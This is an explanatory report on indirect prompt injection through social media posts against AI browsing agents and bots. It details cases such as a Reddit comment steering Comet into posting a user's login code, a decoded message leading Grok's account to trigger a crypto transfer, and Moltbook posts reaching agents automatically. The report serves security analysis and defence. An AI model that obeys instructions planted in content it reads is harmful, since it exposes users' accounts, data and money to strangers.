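# Social media posts as a channel for indirect prompt injection against browsing agents

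## How can a public post give instructions to an AI agent?

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system that reads the material during a task follows them even though its user never gave them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, called this the primary new threat to browsers with a built-in AI agent. Such a browsing agent reads web pages and acts on them for a user, for example by clicking, typing or posting. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Gemini in Google's Chrome all offer one.

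Much of the content on social media is user-generated, meaning posts, comments, reviews, profiles and other text or images that the public can add to a site. Security engineers count all of it as untrusted content, which is anything on a page that the site's owner cannot vouch for. Advertisements and material embedded from elsewhere are also untrusted content.

### From the click to the context

A user might make a harmless request, such as clicking "summarize this thread" on a discussion where forty strangers have commented on which dishwasher to buy.

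The browser software first converts the page into a format the model can process. This may be a screenshot, text from the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the tree of elements from which a browser builds a page, or the accessibility tree, a more compact version that browsers produce for screen readers. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) gave its agents the accessibility tree. In any of these formats, the model usually receives the site's own buttons, the original post and the comments together.

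Next the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page into the context, the single stream of text and images that a model works from. Before this step, the software can tell exactly which words came from the user and which came from the website. Afterwards there is one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and only more text indicates who wrote what, such as a username in front of a comment or perhaps a label announcing that web content follows. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

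Most of the time, the agent still summarizes the thread correctly. Developers train models to favor the user's words over text from a page, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists that training among the company's defenses. But this is a learned tendency, and no part of the model enforces it as a rule. It is also harder to apply because ordinary threads are full of imperatives. In a thread about leaking dishwashers, one commenter tells everybody to run the machine empty first, and another says to check the hose. A good summary reports this advice, and an agent helping a user fix a leak may have to act on some of it. A hostile comment adds another imperative to the thread, but addresses it to the agent.

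If a system can only return text, an injected instruction can at worst corrupt that text. A browsing agent's output may also be an action. The browser carries it out, captures the new page and adds that page to the context. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interaction history, which holds the user's instructions, everything the agent has observed and every response it has given. A comment the agent read in the second step can therefore still influence the tenth, and the same history may contain an email it opened before it reached the thread.

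### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than browsing agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* for a weakness in early applications built on language models. Developers joined a fixed instruction and a user's text into one string, so a user could write text that displaced the instruction. This is direct prompt injection, in which the person talking to the system attacks the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the system, and the victim is usually the user whose access the system is using.

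Many people use "prompt injection" for any attempt to talk a model out of its rules. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, calls that jailbreaking and reserves "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. The distinction matters because a developer who thinks the worst case is an embarrassing chatbot answer may decide that the model's maker is responsible for fixing the problem.

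One of the first public cases happened on social media within days of Willison's post. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Strangers put instructions in their tweets, and the bot posted an absurd accusation against a US senator and disclosed its developers' instructions. By today's definition, this was indirect injection, because the bot received the tweets as material for its task and its operator had written none of them.

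*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can plant instructions where the application is likely to look, and so reach other people's systems remotely. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker types the prompts directly. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and the threats they listed include data theft, fraud, falsified summaries and self-spreading messages. They also mentioned social media posts as a place to plant text.

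### Three agents that read strangers' posts

Three kinds of agent appear repeatedly below. A timeline summarizer condenses a feed or a thread for one person. A complaint sorter reads customers' messages to a company, identifies each one's topic and sends it to the right team. A brand monitor tracks public comments about a company and alerts staff when something needs attention.

Commercial products of both business types are easy to find. Cassidy describes a workflow that starts when a comment, review or mention arrives from a social network. The workflow classifies the message, looks up the author's history and any linked customer records, and routes the case. Replit documents an agent that watches mentions of a brand on X, summarizes them, sends the relevant ones to the chat service Slack and archives them in Notion, a shared workspace. Sprout Social plans to extend its agent Trellis beyond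 social listening and into the company's inbox, publishing and reporting tools, according to destinationCRM's *Sprout Social Unveils Social Intelligence Platform and Trellis Expansion* (2026).

Many of these products receive posts through a data connection to the platform and never open a web page. This makes little difference for injection, because the stranger's text enters the model's context either way.

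| Agent | What it reads | Private data it can reach | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline summarizer | Feeds, threads and comments that its user opens | In an agentic browser, whatever the user's logged-in accounts show, such as email and direct messages | Report to the user; in an agentic browser also click, type, post and visit other sites |
| Complaint sorter | Comments, reviews, mentions and messages to a company | Customer records and earlier correspondence | Label, rank and route cases; in some setups, reply |
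| Brand monitor | Public posts that mention a brand | Often little; internal chats and archives if its permissions cover reading them | Alert staff and write to an archive; in some setups, publish |

The agents also differ in how an attacker can reach them. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where planted text waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text to the system, for instance by email. An attacker targeting a timeline summarizer depends on the intended user opening the thread that contains the post. The complaint sorter and the brand monitor start work when somebody mentions the company, so a public post that mentions it reaches them much as an email would.

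The remaining columns of the table show what determines how much damage an injection can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to communicate with the outside. A stranger's instruction can then make the agent fetch something private and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison counts any web request that a tool makes as communication with the outside, and even a link that the agent offers the user to click.

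All three agents meet the condition about untrusted content, because they read strangers' posts. The other two conditions vary. A summarizer that receives the text of one thread and returns a paragraph has almost nothing to steal. The same summarizer in an agentic browser logged in to the user's accounts completes the trifecta, because it can read the user's inbox and send data out through the comment box under the thread. A complaint sorter has access to customer records, so the risk depends largely on whether it posts public replies itself or leaves that to an employee. The brand monitor in Replit's description writes only to the company's own chat and archive, so an outsider has little chance of getting data out.

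An outsider may still get a message in, such as a false alarm that sends the staff after a nonexistent crisis. The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it does not cover this or the other harmful actions that OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists as possible results of an attack, such as sending money and deleting cloud files.

### Why the browser's own protections do not help

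Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep hostile pages away from private ones. Each page has an origin, made up of the scheme, host and port in its address, and a script on a page from one origin cannot read a page from another. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* says the purpose is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. For example, a script on a forum cannot read the webmail in the next tab. The policy does not stop a person from copying a line from the webmail and pasting it into the forum, because the person chose to do it.

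A browsing agent, like a person, can read one page, remember it, and type into another without any script crossing between origins. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent itself becomes a channel for data between sites. This can happen without an attacker, they add, for example when a user asks for a summary of a page that has another site embedded in it, and the agent writes the embedded material into a text box on the outer site. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a 2025 report from the browser maker Brave, Chaikin and Sahib called the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against attacks that exploit the agent in this way, after they steered Comet with a Reddit comment. Forbidding agents to cross between sites altogether would be too restrictive, since crossing is a large part of their use. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping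 cart on another.

Cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites, is closer to what happens with posts. An attacker gets code onto a legitimate site, and visitors' browsers run it as if it were the site's own. *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 security textbook, uses a Facebook post as its classic example. If the platform failed to check what people submit, a post could contain a script. The platform would store the script and serve it to everyone who loaded the post, and in each reader's browser it could do whatever that reader can do on the site. The same-origin policy gives no protection, because the script comes from the site's own origin.

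In what Villa and Tan call cross-site prompting, an attacker posts malicious instructions on an honest site, and a visitor's AI agent reads them. The attack resembles cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants a script that runs in the visitor's browser. Cross-site prompting is worse in one respect, because a script injected into a forum gets the powers of the forum's origin, while an agent following a stranger's instructions may have the user's access to every site where the user has logged in. It is also less reliable for the attacker, since a browser runs the script every time and a model may ignore the instructions.

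Websites control cross-site scripting by cleaning up what users submit. MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* notes that the attack requires a site that puts outside input on a page without making sure it cannot run as code. The standard remedy in the *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is output encoding. The site replaces each character that a browser would treat as the start of code, such as the angle bracket that opens a tag, with a sequence that the browser only displays as that character. The post looks the same to readers, and no script runs. OWASP warns that researchers keep finding ways past particular sanitizing tools, but these bugs can be fixed because HTML has a formal grammar that browsers follow.

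No character or word in English marks where information ends and an order begins, as an angle bracket marks a tag in HTML, so a filter has nothing definite to remove. A filter that deleted every imperative would also delete the advice about the dishwasher hose, and it would miss an order phrased as a statement of fact. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes an engineer who posts as Glyph, who argues that older injection flaws were syntax errors and could be fixed by correcting the syntax, whereas a model's input has no formal syntax to correct.

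Willison at first hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, which is roughly how developers solved the injection problem in databases. By April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model designs. When Chaikin and Sahib recommended in 2025 that browsers separate instructions from data, Willison (2025) replied in *Agentic Browser Security* that nobody had yet shown a convincing way for a model to distinguish them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, despite having a commercial incentive to sound confident. These judgments are about the model and don't settle how much protection the system around it can provide.

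### What a social platform adds

An attacker could put the same sentence on their own website, which would be easier in some ways. Wang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who owns the page and controls all of it from a user of the site who controls only a fragment, such as a Reddit comment. The commenter cannot redesign the page around the sentence, and the platform can remove the comment.

A commenter needs only an account, not a website. The owner of a hostile website also has to attract visitors, for example by manipulating search rankings, as Greshake and colleagues mention. A social network already has an audience, and its feeds, replies and notifications carry the text to it. Because of this reach, Google's automated tests of Chrome's agent prioritize user-generated content on social media, which Parker groups with advertisements as "broad-reach vectors".

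The page is also one that the user chose and trusts. A browser can warn people away from a domain that exists to attack them, but it can hardly block Reddit or X because of one comment. Checking the origin doesn't separate good text from bad either, because a stranger's comment, the platform's menus and the user's direct messages can all come from the same origin. Even a same-origin policy that bound agents as strictly as scripts would let an agent read the comment and then open the messages.

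## What have researchers shown against AI browsers that read web pages and comments?

In the best-documented attack on an AI browser through a social media post, engineers at Brave steered Perplexity's Comet with a single Reddit comment in July 2025. Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own agent at the time. Chaikin and Sahib write that they found the flaw while comparing that agent with rival products.

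### A comment, a click and a reply

Chaikin and Sahib put their instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from readers until they click on it. Comet could still read the text. In the demonstration, a user who was logged in to Gmail in the same browser opened the Reddit post and clicked the button to summarize the page.

The user did nothing after that click. The assistant read the email address on the user's Perplexity account page and a one-time login code in the user's Gmail, then posted both as a reply to the original comment. An attacker watching the thread could have used them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

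This attack has all three elements of Willison's trifecta, and the way it sends out the stolen data is what is most specific to social media. Someone who plants text on an ordinary web page usually needs a server to receive the data, and a browser can refuse to contact a server it doesn't know. Here the data left in a Reddit reply. A rule against unfamiliar sites would have done little to stop this, because the user already used Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail.

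Chaikin and Sahib attribute the flaw to Comet passing part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They think separating the two would not be enough. Once a model has received untrusted content, they write, the browser should treat the model's output as potentially unsafe and check it against what the user asked for. They also ask why a browser would need access to someone's email to summarize a Reddit discussion.

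Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and released a first fix, which Brave tested the next day and found incomplete. On August 11 Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. A test on August 13 suggested that the patch now worked, and Brave published on August 20. Later testing showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, so Brave added a correction to its post and reported the problem again.

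Perplexity replied publicly that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Perplexity and Brave may be describing different things, because a patch can stop the comment Brave used but leave the browser open to another comment with the same aim. The published record doesn't show how much Perplexity's patch covers.

### Comet before and after the Reddit test

Perplexity knew about this class of attack before it launched Comet. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the assistant in April 2025, and Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* described the results in February 2026. The testers first divided the system into the user's machine, which holds cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chats. They then examined each tool that moves data between the two, such as those for fetching a page or searching the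 browsing history.

From this map, the testers developed five working attacks. In each, when the user asked for a summary of a page that the testers controlled, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. None of the five used a social media post.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch." Three months after the audit, Brave again extracted data from Gmail, this time through Reddit. One audit result helps explain how Perplexity could close those gaps and still be vulnerable. The assistant recognized one attack page as fraudulent after a trivial change to its wording, but the attack worked without the change. If such small details determine whether an attack succeeds, a fix that stops every known attack page gives limited assurance against new ones. Perplexity has since published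 BrowseSafe, a detector for planted instructions.

Brave returned to Comet in October 2025 with *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, in which Chaikin and Sahib tested a feature that lets users capture part of a page as an image and ask questions about it. The image contained instructions too faint for a person to notice, but Comet extracted them and passed them to the model with the user's question. A filter that inspects only a page's text would miss this attack. Brave ran the test on a page it had prepared, but social feeds are also full of images. Brave reported the flaw on October 1 and published on October 21, and its timeline records no fix.

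The same post describes Fellou, another agentic browser, which had some resistance to hidden instructions but treated the visible text of a page as trusted. Telling the assistant to go to a website was enough to expose the user to an attack, even without asking for a summary, because the browser then sent the page's text to the model. Instructions in that text could override the user's request. Brave told Fellou about the problem in August, and Brave's timeline again shows no fix. At Opera's request, Brave held back another finding, about the Opera Neon browser, and released it later.

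### The same weakness in other browsers

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reported attacks on several agentic browsers. It doesn't name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor and the finder of a flaw agree on when and how to publish it.

The report sorts the attacks by the path that data takes:

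- Untrusted content enters the chat.
- Private data from the user's accounts enters the chat.
- Data from the chat changes something in the user's browser or accounts.
- Data from the chat goes out to the internet.

The harm grows as an attacker combines these paths. Untrusted content alone can make an agent repeat a falsehood. One agent reported that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon after reading a planted document. If the agent can also reach the internet, it can leak the conversation to the attacker. If it can fetch private data too, it can also leak the contents of the user's accounts.

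The testers also found that attacks could harm users by changing their browsers and accounts. One of their pages silently logged the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Another attack could fill the user's browsing history with sites they had never chosen to visit.

Most of these tests used pages and files that the researchers had prepared, but one used Instagram. The researchers sent the user a direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the Instagram page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and passed them to the attacker. A direct message isn't a public post, but a stranger can send one. Trail of Bits says the same kind of attack can affect any site that shows content from other users, including X, LinkedIn, Reddit and Wikipedia.

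Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents as a long-term remedy. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely. If it held one origin, the agent could contact only that origin, and if it held several, the agent could make no requests. This rule would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, which mixed content from Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail. It would give less protection in the Instagram case, where the hostile message and the user's contacts share an origin. The rule would block a request to an outside server, but the agent could still send the data through Instagram's chat, which is one of the exfiltration routes Trail of Bits describes.

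In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) assumed that prompt injection would succeed and asked how much of the browser's older protection remained. In late January and early February 2026, the two University of Washington researchers used their own test pages on two separate domains to test seven products: Atlas, Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, Copilot in Microsoft Edge, Brave's Leo and Firefox AI Mode.

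The agents differed in whether they read frames, which are areas of a page that display separately loaded content, such as an advertisement. Gemini, Claude, Comet, and Atlas in Agent Mode (the setting in which it acts on pages) read frames from other origins. The other agents did not read frames even from the page's own origin. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode also read what the user had typed into a password field, which the screen shows only as dots.

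Roesner and Kohlbrenner succeeded in stealing data only on Atlas. In one demonstration the outer page took text from an embedded frame, and in another the frame took text from the page around it, as a hostile advertisement might. They found that the agents in Claude, Comet and Gemini also had the access such an attack needs, but those three refused when asked to do what the page instructed, while Atlas complied. The researchers had not tried to write sophisticated injections, and they warn that a better one might succeed. They conclude that in these four products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions.

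The study provides more evidence about access than about attacks through comments. Its hostile pages contained a form that submitted the stolen text, but someone who can only post comments on Reddit cannot add a form. That attacker would have to use Reddit's own reply box or lure the agent to another page.

The researchers also found that some agents, including Comet, combined what they had read on different sites into one memory. Even without an injection, an agent could therefore repeat a false phone number from a fake bank page when later asked an innocent question about the bank.

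The University of Washington reports that the researchers had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, that Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, and that Anthropic and Firefox did not answer. OpenAI declined because it thought the report lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the paper calls its attack on Atlas a full proof of concept. Neither the paper nor the university mentions a resulting change to any product. Microsoft, which makes one of the seven browsers, funded part of the work through gifts.

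In June 2026 Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that tests whether agentic browsers follow the same-origin policy. They found that existing agentic browsers frequently violated it, both in ordinary use and under attack.

### Disclosures from summer and autumn 2026

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from June 2026, covers Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for other companies' agents. Brave asked Tabstack to summarize a page Brave controlled, and the agent sent the conversation history to Brave's server instead.

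Also in June, the security company LayerX tested five agentic browsers and Claude's extension with a page it had built. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that all six copied login credentials from the user's work repository on GitHub and sent them out. The credentials were a harmless test file.

SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reports that the security company Zenity showed in March that it could reach local files and a password vault through Comet, then presented a broader set of attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. CTech lists five affected products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Such findings can become outdated quickly, as Copilot had seemed unable to act on pages at all when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it about six months earlier.

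SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes an attack on Atlas that began with a comment on X. The user asked for something routine, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. A stranger's comment in the thread sent the agent to a page that Zenity's researchers controlled. The agent then either sent phishing messages to all of the user's contacts on WhatsApp or ordered goods from Amazon to the attacker's address. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in January, but according to SecurityWeek there is no easy patch, because the attack relies on the agent's core ability to read web content and act on it across logged-in sites.

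Zenity used an email to attack Claude in Chrome. A user who asked for a summary of recent mail could lose the contents of the inbox and the files in Google Drive. Zenity also showed takeovers of Slack and X accounts. Anthropic had classified the reports as "informative," a label that bug-reporting programs generally use for issues they don't think need an immediate fix. The extension left beta later in August and became available on all paid plans, with built-in defenses against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

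The table covers the tests in which the agent read the hostile instructions as content.

| Test | Products | Where the instructions were | What vendors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025 | Comet | **Social content:** a Reddit comment | Perplexity issued fixes; Brave found them incomplete |
| Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025 | Comet and Fellou | Researchers' pages | No fix on record at publication |
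| Trail of Bits, January 2026 | Several, unnamed | **Social content:** an Instagram message; also researchers' pages and files | Vendors declined coordinated disclosure |
| Trail of Bits, February 2026 | Comet, before its launch | Researchers' pages | Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026 | Seven; complete attack on Atlas only | Researchers' pages | No change on record |
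| Brave, June 2026 | Tabstack | Researchers' page | Mozilla fixed it within three weeks, and Brave verified the fix |
| LayerX, June 2026 | Six | Researchers' page | OpenAI fixed Atlas; Anthropic's patch failed, LayerX says; Perplexity closed the report without acting; Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond |
| Zenity, August 2026 | Five | **Social content:** a comment on X, leading to a researchers' page (Atlas); an email (Claude) | Both unpatched at publication |

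Three further disclosures concern malicious browser extensions rather than posts or web pages. In July, Manifold Security showed that another installed extension could trigger Claude in Chrome's built-in tasks and make it read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) described one extension that could steer Claude and the assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. In November, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension could run code on a user's computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Anthropic's desktop app, which the company is retiring. In all three cases, the attacker has to get an extension into the victim's browser, which is much harder than posting a comment.

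### How far the demonstrations reach

One successful attack is enough to show that a stranger's post can steer an agent into a user's other accounts. Brave did this with a Reddit comment alone. Zenity used a comment on X together with a page that the researchers controlled, and the Instagram message shows a similar route to private data within a single site. Different teams did the work on different platforms, and Perplexity's acknowledgment supports Brave's report, so it would be hard to attribute the route to one badly built product.

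The three reports involving social content don't show how often such an attack would work. None gives the number of attempts that failed before one succeeded, or how often the final version worked when the researchers repeated it. Researchers naturally refine an attack until it succeeds and then publish the success. LayerX's six out of six counts products, not attempts. The refusals that Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded don't measure safety any better, since they came from one simple test. Measuring a success rate would require running the same attacks many times against a fixed version of each browser.

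The demonstrations do not show that criminals use the method. Researchers planted the instructions in every case, and several had commercial reasons to look for striking results. Brave competes with Perplexity, and LayerX and Zenity sell security products. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that criminals do not use the method, because an agent works inside the user's own logged-in session. A mail provider's records may show nothing more suspicious than the user opening the inbox.

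## What happens when agents read and act on live social feeds?

People outside security research have been steering AI agents through public posts since 2022. Early attempts produced embarrassing replies. In May 2026, a stranger on X moved at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency out of a wallet tied to an AI chatbot's account.

### Bots that answered anyone

In September 2022, strangers manipulated the remoteli.io bot, which replied to tweets about remote work, by writing instructions into their tweets. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that hundreds of people tried the trick as word spread, and that the bot then shut down. The bot could only post text, so the damage was limited to its operator's reputation. Ars Technica thought prompt injection in general might mostly make a bot or its company look foolish.

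The trick came back as a game in May 2024. A user on X told a suspected bot to drop its instructions and draw a horse in text characters, and the account did. According to Know Your Meme, the user's post about it drew more than 1.8 million views in four days, though the trick failed for many people who copied it. Users also tried it on political accounts. That August, the Australian university UTS (2024) described a network of at least 5,000 fake accounts on X, which the security company CyberCX had linked to a language model in China. UTS reported that such replies had exposed some of the suspected bots. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes users doing the same during the US campaign.

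A failed attempt proves little, because some bots never read their replies. Clemson University researchers found such a network in 2024. Their paper, *Digital Yard Signs*, reports that its accounts posted only replies to other people and did not respond when anyone answered. A successful attempt isn't certain proof of a bot either, since a human behind the account can play along.

### Grok's replies and Bankrbot's payments

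When people tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X, it replies in ordinary public posts. In 2025, another company's program began acting on those posts.

That program was Bankrbot, which takes instructions in everyday language from posts on X. A user can tag it and ask it to create a cryptocurrency token or send tokens to someone. Bankr, the company behind it, automatically provides a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

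Grok's replies on X began triggering token launches in early March 2025, when a user asked it to suggest a name for a token that Bankrbot could create. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created it. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) counted 17 tokens created through Grok's replies, and DRB alone reached a market value above $30 million. In The Block's account, a person asked for a name and Bankrbot treated Grok's answer as an order. This account is simpler than the AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, which presents the episode as a chatbot exploiting a loophole.

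Bankr's developers then set Bankrbot to stop responding to Grok. By that time, trading in the new tokens was generating fees for the wallet. Bankr's co-founder, who posts as Deployer, said the block was meant to keep Grok's future fees safe. Bankless reported that the wallet had since received at least another $600,000 in fees.

On May 4, 2026, with the connection open again, an attacker posted an encoded message on X and got Grok to decode it. Grok posted the decoded text as a reply. The text contained a payment order addressed to Bankrbot, which sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to the attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed this sequence from posts about the incident because the original message had already disappeared. The transfer is recorded on the public ledger of Base, the blockchain Bankrbot used.

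Bankr lets an account's posts control its wallet. That rule is reasonable for a person, who decides what to post, but Grok's account publishes text at the request of strangers. Anyone who could get Grok to write a particular sentence could therefore spend the money in Grok's wallet, so the attacker did not need the private key. Bankrbot treated the order as authorized because Grok's account had posted it, and it could not determine from the reply who had initiated the payment.

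Decoding a puzzle is normal work for a chatbot, and Bankrbot is built to carry out payment orders. Training Grok to resist planted instructions would only partly help, because Grok would have to refuse a harmless-looking task because of what another company's software might do with the answer. The attacker prompted Grok directly, but the indirect injection happened at Bankrbot, which read the attacker's words in a reply from the wallet's own account.

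### How much the attacker took, and what came back

Reports put the loss from the Grok-linked wallet between $150,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at nearly $174,000 in its text, despite the lower figure in its headline. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives two ranges, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000.

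The sources agree on the number of tokens, so their dollar estimates differ only because of the price used. Three billion DRB is worth $150,000 at 0.005 cents per token and about $200,000 at 0.0067 cents. The attacker sold everything quickly, and MEXC carried a report that the price crashed and then recovered, so estimates made an hour apart could easily differ by this much. BeInCrypto's $174,000 is the value at the time of the transfer and is probably the best single figure.

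Deployer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with DRB's holders. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept part of the money as an informal reward for finding the bug. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the incident theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

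According to the report that MEXC carried, all the funds returned to Grok's wallet, converted into two other currencies. This may mean only that everything the attacker sent back arrived there. Bankr's figure of 80% is more specific, and even the group that disputed Bankr's account used it. Either way, the recovery depended on finding the attacker and pressuring him, and a more careful thief would have been harder to find.

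Deployer explained that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they put a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including limits on the keys that programs use to connect and a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies.

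The block covers only Grok. Any other account that posts AI-written text on request could create the same vulnerability if it has a Bankr wallet. The switch is a more general remedy, but an owner has to turn it on, and Bankr said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Bankr would be safer if it ignored public replies until a wallet's owner allowed them.

A later incident suggests that the problem may have persisted. Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It temporarily locked its system and promised to reimburse users. In MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributes the breach to the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot. His explanation is an informed guess, since Bankr said at the time that it was still working through the details. Xian also found $440,000 in three wallets linked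 to the attacker, though the amount stolen may differ.

xAI has since connected its products to larger sums. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) reported in September that users of Grok Bot can link bank, card and investment accounts. The announcement describes a user asking the bot for help with spending and investments, which is a different arrangement from a wallet that obeys public replies.

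### Moltbook and the half-hour timer

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site, modeled on Reddit, where AI agents post and their owners watch. Meta bought it in March. Many of its members run on OpenClaw. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* describes OpenClaw as an open-source, self-hosted agent that can run commands on a computer and send emails.

An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a "skill", a file that explains how to use a service. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that this skill includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a task that runs every 30 minutes by default. At each heartbeat, the agent downloads another file from Moltbook and follows its directions, which include checking direct messages and fetching the newest posts. The posts then enter the agent's context, and the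 agent can comment, vote, open a link or use any other tools its owner has given it.

An OpenClaw agent can read a hostile post without any user action, even while its owner is asleep. Brave's attack on Comet, by contrast, needed a user to open the right Reddit thread and ask for a summary. The attacker also doesn't have to guess which page the victim will visit, because the newest posts go to every agent that requests them.

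Whoever controls Moltbook can also change what connected agents do at their next heartbeat by changing the file they download. The site's early security was weak. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw that exposed sensitive data, and Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an exposed database through which anyone could take control of agents on the site.

In practice the timer is loose. The heartbeat file is worded as a reminder, with a suggestion to check the feed every few hours. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and they infer that people run most of the agents interactively. Humans also write some of the posts, since an owner can tell an agent to publish a given text. Michael Riegler, who studied the site's first days, said in Simula's *New security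 risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people were manipulating the bots and the bots were manipulating each other.

George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the conversations between agents were "mostly performative" and partly fake, but also a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about. Both can be true, because an agent that reads a hostile post faces the same risk whether an AI or a person wrote it.

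### Zenity's harmless link

Researchers at Zenity, the company behind the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on Atlas, tested how many agents on Moltbook would act on a stranger's post. They published posts linking to a harmless page of their own and recorded the requests it received. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique IP addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States and 72 in Germany.

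Several agents can share one address, which makes the true number of agents higher than the number of addresses. Agents in the same home or office usually share an address, as do agents that send their traffic through the same company network. One operator can also run many agents from one machine, and they would all look like a single visitor.

In other cases, there may be fewer agents than addresses. An agent on a home connection or a mobile network may get a new address during the week, and one behind a commercial privacy service may use a different address for every visit. Search engines, automated security scanners and people who saw the posts could also visit the page. Zenity Labs says it recorded only agents that followed the links, but an address alone doesn't reveal what kind of visitor is using it. The map of countries has a similar weakness, because an agent on a rented server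 appears in the country where the server is.

The researchers use both readings, reporting more than 1,000 agent endpoints in their summary and hundreds of active agents in their conclusion. They call the result a lower bound because Moltbook's crowded feed and posting limits kept each post in view for only a few minutes. That is a good reason to think more agents would have followed the link if they had seen it, but it doesn't correct for visitors who were not agents or for agents that changed address. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than "hundreds, and possibly more than a thousand".

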